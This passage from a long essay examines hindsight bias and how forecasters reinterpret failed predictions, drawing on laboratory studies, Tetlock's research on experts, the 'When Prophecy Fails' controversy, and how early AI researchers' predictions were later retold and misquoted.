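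In an experiment with 66 students, Biais and Weber found that hindsight bias lowered estimates of volatility. They then tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased bankers performed worse, even after allowing for overconfidence and experience. According to Roese and Vohs, the more biased bankers also earned less. A correlation can't show that the bias caused the poor performance. Hindsight bias could harm technology forecasters in the same way, because a forecaster who has forgotten being wrong by ten years will probably give too narrow a range of dates next time.

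Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, cited by Cassar and Craig, took a more favorable view of hindsight bias in 2000, treating it as a by-product of learning from feedback. On this account, people who cannot retrieve an old estimate rebuild it from their current knowledge, which has improved since they made the estimate. The false memory is a side effect of a useful process, keeping knowledge up to date.

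Fischhoff and Beyth had already given an example in which such updating is plainly correct. An urn contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets two of each colour. The fifth ball is blue, so the estimated chance of drawing blue should rise above 50%. But someone who estimated 50% before the fifth draw has no reason to remember giving a higher number.

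Forgetting an old estimate harms people who want to know how good they are at guessing, but not those who only want to know what is in the urn. Fischhoff and Beyth considered the objection that only the current estimate matters, and replied that people's estimates after the event are usually distorted too. They imagined a person who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen, and remembered having said 50%. This person resolves to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance, and is surprised again by an event they rate at 30%. The bankers' results suggest that forgetting old estimates harms work that depends on judging one's own uncertainty, such as predicting when a technology will arrive.

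### What reduces the bias

Hindsight bias tends to survive even clear warnings, according to a 1988 study by Bukszar and Connolly that Cassar and Craig cite. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In an experiment they describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, and then learned which was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

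In several studies, people who had to think of ten ways another outcome might have come about showed more bias than people who had to think of two. Ten are hard to find, and people apparently take the difficulty as a sign that the other outcome was never likely. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three. The fusion engineer could write down two ways the plant might have been finished on time.

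Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but when Guilbault and colleagues pooled studies of the bias, those that tried to reduce it did not have smaller effects than the others. The comparison may have mixed effective methods with ineffective ones, or researchers may have tried to reduce the bias mainly where it was strong. Neither explanation is established, so the method is worth trying but can't be relied on to remove the bias.

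The essay *Hindsight bias*, part of an online series about reasoning, tells readers to write their predictions down in advance. It supports this with Fischhoff's argument that people who underestimate past surprises are testing their beliefs too weakly. The argument is good, but it isn't experimental evidence that people with records learn more. The students in the Nixon study wrote their predictions on questionnaires, which the researchers kept, and still misremembered them, so a record has to be somewhere its author will reread it.

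Even then, the record corrects only the forecaster's memory of the forecast. The forecaster may still believe that the outcome was inevitable, and people may still disagree about what a vague forecast such as Ballmer's meant.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments lacked most of the reasons a public forecaster has to revise a prediction. Students in one of Fischhoff's experiments filled in their questionnaires anonymously, and Cassar and Craig's founders spoke to a survey interviewer after their ventures had ended. None of them was using the answer to raise money or facing a critic with a copy of the original forecast. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham inferred from an asymmetry in the effect that its main cause may be cognitive rather than motivational. This may well be true of experimental subjects with little at stake, but it tells us little about an executive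 whose reputation depends on the answer.

The experiments also measured changes in remembered probabilities, so they would not detect a forecaster who remembers a prediction correctly but reinterprets it. Metcalfe could have recited his column perfectly in a memory test and still given the newspapers a milder account of what it meant. Hindsight bias makes it plausible that a forecaster who gives a false account of an old prediction is honestly mistaken, but the experiments don't measure how often such accounts are excuses.

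The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a book that applies the Nixon study to intelligence analysts. According to the book, analysts rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear," very surprised by events. A colleague could not tell an analyst who has misremembered an estimate from one who is hiding a mistake. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the original forecast and the forecaster's explanation of why it failed. Philip Tetlock collected both from political experts.

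## Interviews and field studies of people whose forecasts failed

In the early 1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line towards the Soviet Union was driving its leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but that it would never change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms more radical than either side had expected. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that nobody had been close to right, yet virtually everybody felt that they had been. Conservatives, for instance, now said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform.

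To detect this in experts, Tetlock needed forecasts that they had made before the event. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and promised them confidentiality. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, according to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The project ran for almost 20 years. Collins describes a typical question in *Expert Political judgment*. An expert considered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

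The experts barely did better than giving every outcome a one-in-three chance. When they were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

Tetlock also went back to many of the experts once he knew the outcomes. He asked them to recall their original probabilities, say how strongly they still believed the theory behind the forecast, and rate their agreement with explanations of what had happened. He reported these interviews in papers in the late 1990s, including *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), and later in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

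### Seven defences

Tetlock called these explanations belief-system defences, because each lets an expert keep a theory after a forecast based on it has failed. He distinguished seven kinds. In a hypothetical example, an analyst forecast in 2015 that at least half the new lorries sold in her country in 2025 would be electric, provided the government kept its purchase grant. Her theory was that battery prices decide what hauliers buy. The share in 2025 was 38%.

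She might say that the conditions of her forecast never held, because the government kept the grant but inflation halved its value. If the government had abolished the grant, she would be right, and the forecast would count as neither a hit nor a miss. But she didn't mention the grant's real value in 2015, so she would be adding a condition after the event.

If a fire had closed the country's main battery factory, she could defend her theory by blaming an outside shock, since the theory was about what hauliers want to buy and nobody expects it to cover fires. Her forecast would be harder to excuse, because something unexpected usually happens in ten years and she should have lowered her probability to allow for it.

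Perhaps parliament came within two votes of banning diesel lorries from cities, which would have pushed electric sales past half. She can then claim she was almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power made much the same claim to Tetlock, saying that the failed coup of August 1991 could easily have succeeded. Those who had predicted the break-up of Canada had a better case, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%. A result that close suggests a forecast of 50% would have been reasonable, but it doesn't justify one of 90%.

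The analyst may say that she was wrong only about timing, and that electric lorries will make up more than half of sales in 2028. This is probably the most useful defence for technology forecasters, because most physically possible inventions could still arrive later.

She may decide instead that nobody can predict the lorry market. That could well be true, but it would have been just as true when she made her forecast in 2015. If she believes it now, she should stop issuing forecasts.

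The forecaster may also reply that she made the right mistake. She says towns that built charging stations too early lost a little money, but towns that built none would have lost far more if she had been right. Some Cold War hawks defended their overestimates of Soviet strength this way. The argument can justify her advice to build the stations, but not a probability that was too high, because she could have given an honest 40% and still told the towns to build.

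Finally, a forecaster can blame bad luck, because unlikely things sometimes happen. This is a reasonable explanation when about three in ten of her 70% predictions fail, but if six in ten fail, she is badly calibrated.

### How the defences slow learning

Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with these defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true did. "Almost right" was one of the most popular defences among those whose forecasts had failed. Tetlock reported average agreement with statements he had supplied, so his figures measure how willing experts were to accept an excuse, not how often they would have thought of one themselves.

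Luck, near misses and outside shocks can also help a forecast come true, so experts whose forecasts succeeded had as much reason to consider them as those whose forecasts failed. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right", Tetlock found that experts welcomed the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it helped defend a failed forecast, and rejected it when it threatened their favoured account of the past. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who disliked ambiguity and preferred simple explanations.

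Tetlock used an old distinction to divide the experts by thinking style into hedgehogs, who apply a single theory widely and confidently, and foxes, who draw on several theories and expect exceptions. He then compared how much each group changed its mind with how much it should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The lorry analyst shows how the comparison works. Suppose that in 2015 she was 80% sure of her theory about battery prices. If it was correct, she thought, there was an 80% chance that electric lorries would reach half of sales. The rival theory was that the number of charging stations decides what hauliers buy, and if that was correct she put the chance at only 20%. Electric lorries then fell short, which had a 20% chance on her theory and an 80% chance on the rival one. Her confidence in her theory should therefore become

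(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5,

a fall of 30 percentage points.

According to Collins's review, foxes whose forecasts failed changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount the rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. A typical fox in the analyst's position would end up 62% sure of the theory, and a typical hedgehog 74%. Some hedgehogs became more confident instead of less.

The same arithmetic explains how a defence has this effect. Suppose the analyst now says that even if battery prices do decide what hauliers buy, a shortfall was always quite likely, and raises its probability on her theory from 20% to 60%. Her new confidence is

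(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.75.

She has followed Bayes' rule correctly and hardly changed her mind, because she altered one of the numbers after seeing the result.

Experts also misremembered their probabilities. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner describe experts who estimated in 1988 how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they remembered their estimates as, on average, 31 percentage points higher than they had been. One expert had said 20% and remembered 70%. The error was in the same direction as in the memory experiments, but these people were recalling forecasts in their own field. Collins notes that foxes showed less of this error than hedgehogs.

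Tetlock found that thinking style mattered much more than political side, so neither optimists nor pessimists can assume that only their opponents have the problem. But he did not assign people to be foxes or hedgehogs, so he can't show that adopting a fox's habits would make a hedgehog update more. He also studied politics and economics. Engineers may get clearer feedback than political scientists do, although they get little on a long-range technology forecast before its date arrives.

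The results are more troubling because he had promised the experts confidentiality. They made excuses for their failures to an interviewer even though they had no audience to impress. Public forecasters also have a reputation to protect, and they may be the wrong sort of expert, since journalists tend to prefer decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book.

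### When a defence is right

Tetlock warned that some of these defences are valid. If a fire really did stop most lorry production, a shortfall was nearly certain on either theory, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about battery prices. Under Bayes' rule, she should stay 80% sure. An expert's refusal to change their mind therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether they are reasoning well.

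The evidence of bias is the pattern across many experts, since it would be odd if bad luck and outside shocks affected only forecasts that failed. Tetlock also tested directly for double standards by giving experts invented reports of discoveries in the Soviet archives. Experts found more fault with the research when the discovery contradicted their view of history.

In the book, he rescored the forecasts, giving partial credit for those that experts called almost right or merely early. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes, but closing it took extremely generous allowances.

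The claim to have been "wrong only on timing" needs a stricter test, because with enough time many forecasts come true without any insight. Suppose an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each year. If someone wrongly predicts it for this year, it still has a 40% chance of happening within the next ten years and a 64% chance within twenty. The defence is therefore worth little unless the forecaster gives a new date and, preferably, says what would show the theory itself was wrong.

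Past forecasts can also show when the analyst is saying "three years" out of habit rather than estimating the delay. If she predicted 2025 in 2015, 2028 in 2025, and 2031 in 2028, her date has slipped by a year for every year since 2025.

One can also check whether the expected steps are happening. If electric lorries made up 22% of sales in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, it is fair to project that they will reach half by 2027. If their share has been stuck at 38% since 2021, timing is unlikely to be the only problem. The cause of a late success matters as well. If sales pass half in 2028 because the government has finally built enough charging stations, the outcome the analyst predicted will have happened, but it will support the rival theory.

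### The flood that did not come

The best-known field study of a failed forecast concerns a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and described the result in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

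Festinger and his colleagues were testing a theory that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, will hold on to it after events refute it and try harder to convert others. By their account, the group did so. Early on 21 December, after the saucers had repeatedly failed to arrive when expected, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned most reporters away now telephoned the newspapers themselves. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

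*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes most of this, using recently unsealed notes from Festinger's papers. Kelly argues that the group was already recruiting before the flood was due. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently no recipient of an August 1954 letter about the prophecy had published it, but a flying-saucer magazine printed it in September and a sequel in October. Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news since the spring. Kelly also cites Riecken's note of 18 December about "a great deal of proselytizing". That note is weaker evidence, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, and Festinger and his colleagues could count the proselytizing as a response to that failure.

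The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the episode, though Martin had begun looking for an explanation before he left the house. His involvement certainly makes the episode useless as a natural experiment.

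The group soon dissolved. Kelly found no sign that Martin or her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever promoted the failed prophecy again. He concedes that belief in it lasted several days, and that he found no record of the Laugheads formally recanting. All three went on believing in messages from space, but they had held such beliefs before the prediction, so he is surely right that this doesn't prove they still believed in the flood.

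Not everyone accepts that Kelly has overturned the older view, according to a passage from The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). His claim that every major statement in the book is false goes too far, given his own concession about those days. But the book can no longer support the general lesson that failure strengthens belief. Other researchers had already had trouble finding the effect. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which found that a failed prophecy led to more recruiting. His archival work doesn't settle whether the laboratory research on cognitive dissonance is sound.

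### "Our spirits that were lifted"

Kelly says that Martin recanted, but his best evidence shows something closer to reinterpretation. In 1955 she told the editor of the magazine *The Saucerian* that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Charles Laughead suggested to the editor that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Neither said that the prediction had been wrong.

Earlier documents contradict their new interpretation. On the night, Martin acted on the literal meaning herself and repeatedly told her followers to hurry into the back garden to meet the saucers. They had rehearsed a password and removed all the metal from their clothes, which they would have had little reason to do for a spiritual journey.

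Later she dropped the prediction altogether. She became a spiritual teacher under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, none of which describes or defends the 1954 prophecy. New students would not have learned from them that she had predicted a flood that never came. Kelly takes this omission as evidence that she had stopped believing. It may be, but a teacher who still believed would also have had good reason to leave out her most famous mistake.

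Festinger's account of the group changed too, in a way that suited his theory better. In 1956, he and his co-authors counted 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely", with scepticism "quite rare".

Scholars who say that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies may be relying on too few cases of collapse, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. When Kelly checked five cases that one influential review had counted as survivals, he found that two of the groups had disintegrated at once and a third had lost many of its members, and he could not verify what happened to a fourth. Technology forecasting has the same problem. Forecasters who quit after a bad miss seldom give interviews about it, so interviews about failed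 forecasts are mostly with people who kept forecasting.

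## Archives: early predictions in computing and how they were retold

Documents remain available after forecasters have quit, died or stopped giving interviews. Researchers can use them to establish what someone wrote and whether a narrower reading of it appeared before or after the outcome, but not what the forecaster privately believed. A quotation in a magazine is only as accurate as the reporter's notes. Early computing suits this kind of checking because several of its pioneers published predictions with dates and lived to discuss them.

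### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, the social scientist Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had already built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Simon told the audience that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and he predicted four achievements within ten years.

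In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine Omni, Stewart (1994) asked Simon about these predictions. Simon replied that all but the chess prediction had come true within the ten years, but he worded the predictions differently than he had in 1957.

| Subject | Address of 1957 | Interview of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | A computer would be world champion |
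| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A computer would compose "music of aesthetic interest" |
| Psychology | Most theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories would be computer programs |

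The change of wording matters most for music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the 1957 address, in which Simon said that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge had found the result "aesthetically interesting". In 1994, as evidence that his prediction had succeeded, he said he had played computer music from Illinois to several professional musicians, who told him they found it aesthetically interesting. By that standard, the prediction had come true before he made it. But the 1957 version required critics' approval and considerable value, and playing the music privately to a few musicians doesn't establish either.

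Simon similarly loosened the mathematical prediction by dropping the word "new". The Logic Theorist had already found proofs of known theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of Simon's autobiography, he wrote to Russell in October 1956 that the program's solutions involved genuine discovery. In the interview, he did not name the theorem he thought had fulfilled the prediction. The best-known early example of a major new theorem proved with a computer's help is the four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, and mathematicians had planned that proof.

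Simon's own letters count against his claim about psychology. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, quotes his comments on a paper of theirs. They had argued that psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer program only after getting used to working with computers themselves, in the 1970s. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which they expected to be an early convert, ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. Simon called their account of the slow uptake "convincing" and recalled that most of the younger psychologists in his own department had not become believers. If uptake was that slow, most theories in psychology can't have taken the form of programs by 1967. In 1994 he also forgot that his original wording had allowed qualitative statements about programs. That phrase would have helped his case, so someone deliberately improving the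 record would probably have kept it.

Simon treated his chess prediction differently. He said he had been "off by a factor of four" and that a computer would need 40 years to become champion instead of ten. Forty years from the address was 1997, and that May IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. Simon had left the old prediction on record as a miss and given a new date that could also have proved wrong, so this was a very accurate update. Some people wanted a stricter standard. On a mailing list that October, Lee Daniel Crocker argued that Deep Blue would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov.

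The late success gave little support to the theory behind the prediction. Simon had expected computers to play well by searching selectively, as people do. He told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 positions, while the best chess computer could examine 50 million before a move. Deep Blue won mainly by searching even faster. Simon's "alibi" for the delay was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. He did not mention this condition in 1957, although he did mention that the rules might exclude computers.

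Simon and Newell had an early chance to say that they meant something milder. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal within months. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), he thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell answered the charge that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They said they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

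With nine years left before the deadline, Simon and Newell had heard a reader object to the strong reading of their predictions and had defended it. Simon documented no milder standard for the music or the theorem before 1967. He was willing to count a private hearing as a success, so he would surely have accepted credit for a computer symphony that critics loved. His later claims about mathematics, music and psychology are therefore reinterpretations, while his account of chess is mostly fair. In 1998 he was still defending all four predictions. *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) contains an email in which he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

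Hans Berliner, a chess programmer and former student of Simon's, remembered another defence. In a memoir reproduced on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he wrote that Simon always told him such predictions were important because they galvanised the field. Simon may have intended this in 1957, and no document can rule it out. But he told his audience that he based the predictions on recent results and the speed of research, which are reasons to think something will happen. The defence also fits badly with his alibi, because if he meant to galvanise work on computer chess, he failed by his own account. Berliner's memory is also imperfect, since he misdated the address to 1956.

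Other people altered the record too. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, reduces the prediction to beating "a grand master", of whom there were many, and praises Simon's foresight. In *Article*, Vox (2003) reposted an interview with Simon to a chess forum more than two years after his death. Astrobiology Magazine had assembled the answers from his earlier words and said so at the top. One answer blames slow machines for the missed chess date. Anyone who quotes it as part of a real interview will wrongly imply that the interviewer asked Simon the question.

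### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when he included it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who researched the sources of many early AI predictions for a philanthropic organisation, traced it to a 1960 essay. That moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980, but machines could not do all human work in either year.

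The context of Simon's prediction changes its meaning more than the date does. His next sentence was about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at all of it. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still spend her time on law. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough surroundings, some unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. Langlois (2002) judged in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well".

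Muehlhauser concluded from this context that Simon may not have been predicting machines with human-level intelligence. That seems too generous. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so it doesn't weaken the claim that machines could do everything. The essay shows that Simon held a moderate view of employment before the deadline, and quoting him as predicting the end of human work is unfair. But it doesn't narrow his claim about what machines would be capable of. He would have deserved credit if they had become capable of all human work by 1980, so it should count against him that they didn't.

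Writers have shortened Simon's prediction in ways that make him look better or worse. A column in Communications of the ACM raises the question of whether he was right "even if his timing was off", but replaces "within twenty years" with an ellipsis, so readers can't see how far off he was. AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry in an anonymous list of failed forecasts, keeps the twenty years but leaves out the passage on comparative advantage.

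### Minsky in 1967 and 1970

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was often asked for deadlines. In a 1961 discussion, he bet that an IBM computer of the time could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation, I am convinced", few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction came due between 1992 and 1997. Computers could then play chess superbly but could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story, so the prediction failed. Because he wrote "I am convinced", it is hard to recast the prediction as a scenario.

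A more famous but more doubtful quotation appeared in Life magazine on 20 November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable. No such machine existed by 1978.

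Minsky denied having said it. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, he did so as soon as he saw the article, and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, but an immediate denial is much better evidence than one made after 1978, because Minsky had no failed prediction to hide yet. Darrach was also careless. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

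Darrach added that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable optimistic, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Two years later, a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found that only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% expected it to take more than 50. So Darrach probably exaggerated his other sources' optimism as well.

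The quotation should therefore not count as a failed prediction by Minsky. In a 1997 book, he said that he had believed in "realism", as summed up by his colleague John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But in 1967 Minsky had been convinced that a generation would be enough, and the earliest source Muehlhauser found for him endorsing McCarthy's remark is from 1981. He may have changed his mind by 1970, but more likely he was right about Darrach's quotation and misremembered his own view.

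### The perceptron and its official history

In July 1958, the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that could learn. They simulated it on an IBM computer, which learned after about fifty attempts to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The article gave no date for these abilities, but said a first machine able to read and write was expected in about a year, at a cost of $100,000. Rosenblatt's team built a machine that learned to recognise letters and simple shapes, but it could not read or write in any ordinary sense.

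The grandest claims are hard to attribute. The newspaper attributed the prediction of a conscious machine to the Navy, and reported in its own words that Rosenblatt thought perceptrons might be fired to the planets as explorers. An anonymous web page, *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, now presents the remark about the planets as a direct quotation from him. In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt complained that the press had handled the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and said his main interest was how natural brains work.

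Rosenblatt put a narrower aim in writing before the larger claims had been settled, but after the first machine was due. He had also appeared with the Navy when reporters heard the broader claims, and would presumably have accepted some credit if a perceptron had become conscious. His defence is partly fair, but it is impossible to tell from the surviving reports what he told the journalists and what was their own interpretation.

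The sceptics' case against the perceptron went through more changes than his. In 1969, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks. One can be explained with two inputs, each on or off. The perceptron multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it should fire when exactly one input is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, it must satisfy

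t ≥ 0, a > t, b > t, and a + b ≤ t.

The first three conditions make a + b greater than t, so they contradict the last, and no choice of weights works.

Adding another layer of neurons solves the problem, though nobody at the time had a good general way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert predicted that extending perceptrons to more layers would prove "sterile". They based this on intuitive judgement, not proof, and gave no date.

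In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined how the proofs and the prediction came to be treated as a single verdict. The field's accepted version was that Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. Olazaran argued that this reading took hold because it helped to legitimise symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers with explicit symbols and rules and was then gaining institutions and money. Researchers could reasonably have read the same results in other ways. The field rewrote its official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, after researchers had learned to train networks with several layers.

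Rosenblatt's forecasts thus lost and then gained credibility without anyone finding new evidence about what he had said in 1958. While the first history prevailed, they seemed to describe an impossible machine. After the revival, they seemed premature. Today's AI systems do run on neural networks with many layers, but the prediction that the Navy's machine would be ready in a year was still wrong.

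Participants had a stake in both histories. Papert (1988) admitted that he was not a neutral observer, since the standard version gave him a role in what he called a romantic story with the air of a fairy tale. In the same year, he and Minsky reissued their 1969 book with a new epilogue saying that little of significance had changed. They were wrong about how far multilayer networks would go, but they left the original text intact, so readers could check what they had claimed.

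### Sceptics and computer chess

In his reply to Simon and Newell, Bellman gave forecasters an ironic rule: "Never make negative predictions." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came close to making one in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Two years before Simon's chess prediction was due, Dreyfus noted that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell and Simon's program, and wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967, he played Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack at MIT and lost, which AI researchers greatly enjoyed. Dreyfus answered that he had only described the programs of the time.

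The documents support Dreyfus on that point. He wrote in the present tense, before Greenblatt's program existed, so a game in 1967 could not disprove his claim about 1965. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report and found that AI researchers had often misrepresented it. He judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, but admitted he could not know how it would have struck him without 50 years of hindsight.

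Dreyfus's reply fairly clarifies his sentence about chess, but he had encouraged readers to expect a stronger claim. Muehlhauser also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the time. Dreyfus explained this narrower meaning elsewhere in the same report, but in 1972 he expanded the report into a book called *What Computers Can't Do*. Having chosen that title, he would surely have taken some credit if computers had stayed bad at chess. Twenty years later he reissued the book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, which is easier to defend.

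In the Omni interview, Simon said that Dreyfus had mocked the chess program in the 1972 book and lost to Greenblatt's machine shortly afterwards. The game actually took place five years before the book. Dreyfus did mock the program before he lost, but in an earlier document, so a reader who checked only the book could wrongly accuse Simon of inventing the sequence.

David Levy, a Scottish chess master, openly revised his sceptical view of computer chess. In about 1973 he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century, and said that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* sets this beside an interview from 1979, after Levy had won a hard game against a computer. By then he was sure that a computer would "in due course" be a "terrifyingly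 good world champion". He changed his forecast on the evidence of his own games, 18 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. The new forecast had no clear deadline, unlike his 1968 bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, which he won.

Dreyfus and Levy are easier to find in the record than sceptics who made less striking predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened, and few lists of predictions include him. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong announced a paper with two colleagues on five well-known cases, including Dreyfus. A commenter replied that outsiders who turn out right, and groups of experts who are spectacularly wrong, are more likely to become famous. Someone who learns about the 1960s from famous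 quotations will therefore overestimate both the experts' confidence and the outsiders' insight. Statistical scoring of old AI predictions has to deal with the same selection effect.

### Quotations without a reliable source

Collections of bad predictions often include remarks that nobody has traced to the people credited with them. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but no one has found a record of the remark from that time. IBM has suggested that the story grew from a shareholders' meeting in 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for a new machine. The company had expected five orders and got 18. If this is the source, the real forecast was too low, but it concerned only one model and about 20 potential customers.

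Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, did say something like the words people quote. Martech Zone's *Why I Don't Make Predictions Anymore* includes his 1977 statement to the World Future Society that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home". According to the page, he meant a computer that would control the house, not a personal computer. This may be true, but Olsen gave that explanation himself after personal computers had succeeded, as people usually do when they reinterpret a failed forecast. A recording or full transcript of the talk could show whether he was discussing household controls. Without one, his remark should not be listed as either a failed prediction or a misquotation.

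Martech Zone's "verified" list includes a 1949 prediction from Popular Mechanics that future computers "may weigh no more than 1.5 tons". The prediction was correct, since a laptop weighs less than that. The magazine gave an upper limit, but later readers treated it as an estimate.

People say that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, declared in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory "ought to be enough for anybody". Nobody has produced a source from 1981. In a 1996 newspaper column, Gates said he had said some stupid things, but not that. His denial isn't conclusive, since a 1985 InfoWorld editorial had quoted him as saying that Microsoft once thought nobody would need that much memory. He gave a more useful account in a 1989 talk at the University of Waterloo, where he said he had expected the limit to last about ten years, but people began to find it a serious problem after about six.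 Hindsight may have shaped this recollection, but in it he gives a number and admits a mistake. Hardly any list of bad predictions quotes it.

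## Programme and court files: how institutions restate missed targets

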